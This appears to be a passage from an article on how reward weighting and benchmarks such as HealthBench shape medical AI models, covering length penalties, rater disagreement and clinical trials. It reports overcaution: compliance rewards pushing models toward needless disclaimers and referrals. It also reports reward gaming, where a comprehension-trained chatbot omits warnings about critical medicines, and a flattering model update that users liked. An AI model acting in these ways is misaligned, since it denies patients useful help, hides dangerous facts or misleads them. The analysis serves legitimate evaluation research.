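The density penalty divides an answer's rubric score by its length per key phrase. An answer with a rubric score of 10, a length of 400 and 20 key phrases therefore gets 10 / (400 / 20), or 0.5. Stretching it to 800 without adding a key phrase cuts the result to 0.25. The developers also capped the points for extras at twice the points for essentials, so an answer that covers nothing essential earns nothing for its extras. But the density penalty could hurt patients. Explaining a medical term in everyday words makes an answer longer without adding many key phrases, so the formula penalizes it in the same way as padding.

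Raters' preference for long or short answers depends on what they are judging. *Quark Medical Alignment* found that annotators favoured short answers when judging correctness and long ones when judging completeness. Answers that users liked also tended to be long, so the developers balanced the lengths before training on likes and dislikes.

In *CLR-voyance*, Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to help hospital doctors decide what to do next. A language model with access to what later happened to each patient wrote the rubrics used to reward it, and physicians reviewed a sample. The trained model scored 84.9% on the researchers' test, against 77.8% for GPT-5. It led by 21 points on completeness and trailed by three on communication. Its answers were far longer, about 8,300 characters against 3,000, and Nagar and colleagues think the rubric reward made the model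 more likely to list every clinical step. A comparison with the same model before training would show how much of the length was due to the rubrics.

HealthBench Professional, a 2026 test based on clinicians' own tasks, deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Applied to the average lengths above, that rule would deduct 18.5 points from the trained model and 2.9 from GPT-5, which would put GPT-5 ahead by 74.9 to 66.4. The rule was meant for other questions, and hospital doctors may well want the detail. Still, which model ranks first depends on how much weight the scoring gives to the reader's time, which a checklist of medical content leaves out.

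### Disclaimers and needless referrals

Compliance scores, like safety limits, can teach a model to add disclaimers and refer everyone to a doctor, because an auditor notices a missing warning more easily than an unnecessary one. No one seems to have directly measured how strongly a compliance reward has this effect on a health model, so the evidence for the risk is limited to reasoning and examples from the other groups.

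Needless referrals are also hard to judge. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by physicians on whether a model's answer met a given criterion. Physicians disagreed in 25.8% of cases about emergency referrals, compared with 19.2% of cases about hedging (how an answer handles uncertainty). An auditor without medical training is unlikely to do better by judging referrals one at a time.

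A better test would use pairs of questions that differ in a single fact. Suppose two patients on warfarin each have a small bruise from bumping an arm, but one also has black stools, a possible sign of internal bleeding. If the model advises both to go to the emergency department, it is reacting to the word "warfarin" and not to the symptoms.

A hospital also needs to count both missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals. If 20 of every 1,000 messages describe an emergency, a model that refers every sender to hospital will catch all 20 but send the other 980 there unnecessarily.

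### Varying the weights

Any of these failures can go unnoticed in a combined score. If training raised the patients' score from 0.60 to 0.75 and cut the clinicians' score from 0.80 to 0.72, an equally weighted total would go up. A hospital should therefore report each group's score separately, before and after training.

Developers should also train several versions with different weights and plot one group's score against another's. Han and colleagues' three versions give a rough trade-off curve. Raising the weight on hearts from 0 to 0.1 brought 2.4% more hearts for each 1% of helpfulness lost, while raising it from 0.1 to 0.3 brought only 1.5%. Han and colleagues considered the middle version a healthy balance. A similar sweep of fixed weights showed that the weight PiPrO learned often wasn't the best one.

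Sweeps take a lot of computing with large models, since each round of Han and colleagues' training took 256 high-end chips one to two days. A first step that needs less computing is to have the untrained model write several answers to each question and see which answer scores highest under each set of weights. But that model hasn't yet learned to exploit the reward, so this step would not have revealed the goodbyes, and the hospital still has to train at least two or three versions.

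The next check is whether a small change in the weights reverses the model's behaviour. In the warfarin example, the technical reply A outscores the plain reply B once clinicians have more than 53% of the weight, and no panel can confidently say they deserve 54% rather than 52%. Zhao argues that studies should treat this kind of sensitivity as a main result. If small changes in the reward lead to very different behaviour, the researchers have found a fault in the reward's definition and shouldn't announce a winner.

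That standard would be too strict for single answers. A small change in the weights will always change the answers to some questions, and a switch between replies A and B does little harm because both warn the patient about bleeding. A switch to reply C, which leaves the warning out, could do more harm. The hospital could count how often a small change produces an answer that one group rates much worse. It should also train the model twice with identical weights, because random variation in training will change some answers anyway.

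### New raters and new questions

The people who supplied the training data are poor judges of the resulting model because it has learned their particular tastes, and the same applies to AI judges used in training. Nagar and colleagues scored their model with the same kind of rubric and judge used to train it, but they also had physicians compare answers without knowing which model wrote them.

Testing a weighting with new raters doesn't help much if they answer the same question as the original raters. The users who tried OpenAI's update before its release liked it, including its flattery. Meta's live test covered at least a million prompts for each version and confirmed that users left more hearts. Han and colleagues had found that their reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones, but collecting more hearts would not have exposed that weakness.

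A different group therefore needs to check the answers each group liked best. Clinicians could look for errors in the answers patients liked best, and patients could read the answers clinicians liked best and explain what they would do next.

### Rewarding understanding

Developers can also reward a model for whether patients understood it, instead of whether they liked it. *Chatbot To Help Patients Understand Their Health* (Jang, Tran and colleagues, 2025) describes NoteAid-Chatbot, a small model trained this way to explain hospital discharge notes. The chatbot first learned from synthetic conversations about 8,000 synthetic notes. Then, during reinforcement learning, it talked to GPT-4o-mini, which played a patient. After each conversation, the simulated patient took a multiple-choice test on the note, and the score determined the chatbot's reward.

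During this training, the chatbot's messages shrank from about 169 tokens (words or parts of words) to 31, and the researchers measured their reading level at about seventh grade. Thirteen students then played patients in a test with human readers. Those who had talked to the chatbot for 15 minutes answered 72% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% for those who had talked to an expert and 65% for those who had talked to another student. With only four or five students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance.

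A comprehension reward can be gamed too, because it depends only on the questions in the test. In one published example, a lung transplant patient asks when to return to the hospital. The earlier version of the chatbot lists about a dozen symptoms, including severe bleeding and chest pain. The version trained on comprehension mentions only a high temperature and signs of infection. Asked about medicines, it names four of the patient's eleven. The omitted ones include two that stop the body from rejecting the new lungs. One of the four named is Coumadin, a brand of the blood thinner warfarin, so this patient needed the warning about bleeding.

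Jang and colleagues call the loss of information minimal and note that a chatbot can give details over several turns, but that works only if the patient knows to ask. A hospital that rewards a model for patients' understanding should have clinicians write the test, with a question for every fact that would be dangerous to miss.

### HealthBench and its limits

Most developers test health models on HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. The physicians who wrote its rubrics also set the point value of each criterion, with negative points for harmful content. An answer's score is its total points divided by the maximum possible.

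HealthBench is therefore also a weighted sum, and physicians set all the weights. Suppose a rubric for the warfarin question gives 10 points for warning about bleeding, 5 for suggesting another painkiller, 5 for listing danger signs and −8 for a wrong dose. An answer that does all three but gives a wrong dose scores 12 out of 20, or 60%. A short, safe answer that gives only the bleeding warning scores 50%. Because a high total can hide a serious error, a hospital that uses HealthBench should count serious errors separately.

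Physicians often disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, most of which had two raters. Much of the agreement in the other cases could be due to chance, because 77% of all judgements were positive, and two physicians who judged at random in that proportion would agree about 65% of the time. By HealthBench's own measure, agreement between physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and an AI grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

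Removing unusually strict or lenient physicians would hardly reduce disagreement, because differences between individual physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in judgements, while 82% was specific to the case. Missing context or ambiguous wording in the question more than doubled the odds of disagreement, but real medical uncertainty made no difference. Test questions should therefore include the details a clinician would need, although these problems explained only about 3% of the disagreement.

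HealthBench Professional followed in April 2026. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were trying to make models fail, according to its abstract (Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026). Specialists with internet access and no time limit also wrote answers for comparison. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports launch scores of 43.7 for the physicians, 48.1 for GPT-5.4 and 59.0 for the same model in ChatGPT for Clinicians. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 60.5 after the deduction for length, according to LLM Reference's *HealthBench Professional*. LLM Stats' *HealthBench Professional* lists Claude Fable 5 at 66.0, possibly without that deduction. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

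Models now outscore physicians on HealthBench, a test that physicians designed, so clinical knowledge is probably not what limits them on questions like these. But the scores are a much weaker measure of how well the answers work for patients, because the communication criteria record what physicians think a patient would understand. No patient reads an answer, says whether it addressed her worry or decides whether to follow it. A weighting that ignored patient feedback could therefore still produce a model that scores very well.

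### Trials with patients

The most direct test of a weighting is whether patients end up healthier. Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, has tested AI Consult, a tool that reads a clinician's notes during a visit and warns of possible mistakes. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in a study with OpenAI, compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that clinicians using it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

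A trial then measured patient outcomes. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinicians at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool, which ran on GPT-4o. They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts.

| Measure | With AI | Without AI | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
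|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 2.2% | 2.0% | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Experts' rating of the treatment plan | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |
| Patients reporting high satisfaction | – | – | 1.02 (0.70 to 1.49) |

Experts thought care had improved with the tool, patients noticed no difference, and the trial was inconclusive about whether patients' health improved. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the result is also compatible with a small increase. A hospital's verdict on the tool would have depended on which of these measures it used.

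Part of the explanation may be that clinicians often didn't act on the advice, which would limit how much a better reward could help patients. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the tool's most serious alerts and judged 92% mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of those cases and ignored it in 23%.

The trial compared a tool with no tool. No trial seems to have compared two weightings of the same model, and the difference between them would probably be smaller. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in treatment failure from 2.0% to 1.5%, a trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group, and more if it randomised clinicians instead of patients. A trial that measured patients' understanding could need far fewer. If 30% of patients misunderstood what to do under one weighting and 20% under another, about 290 in each group would be enough.
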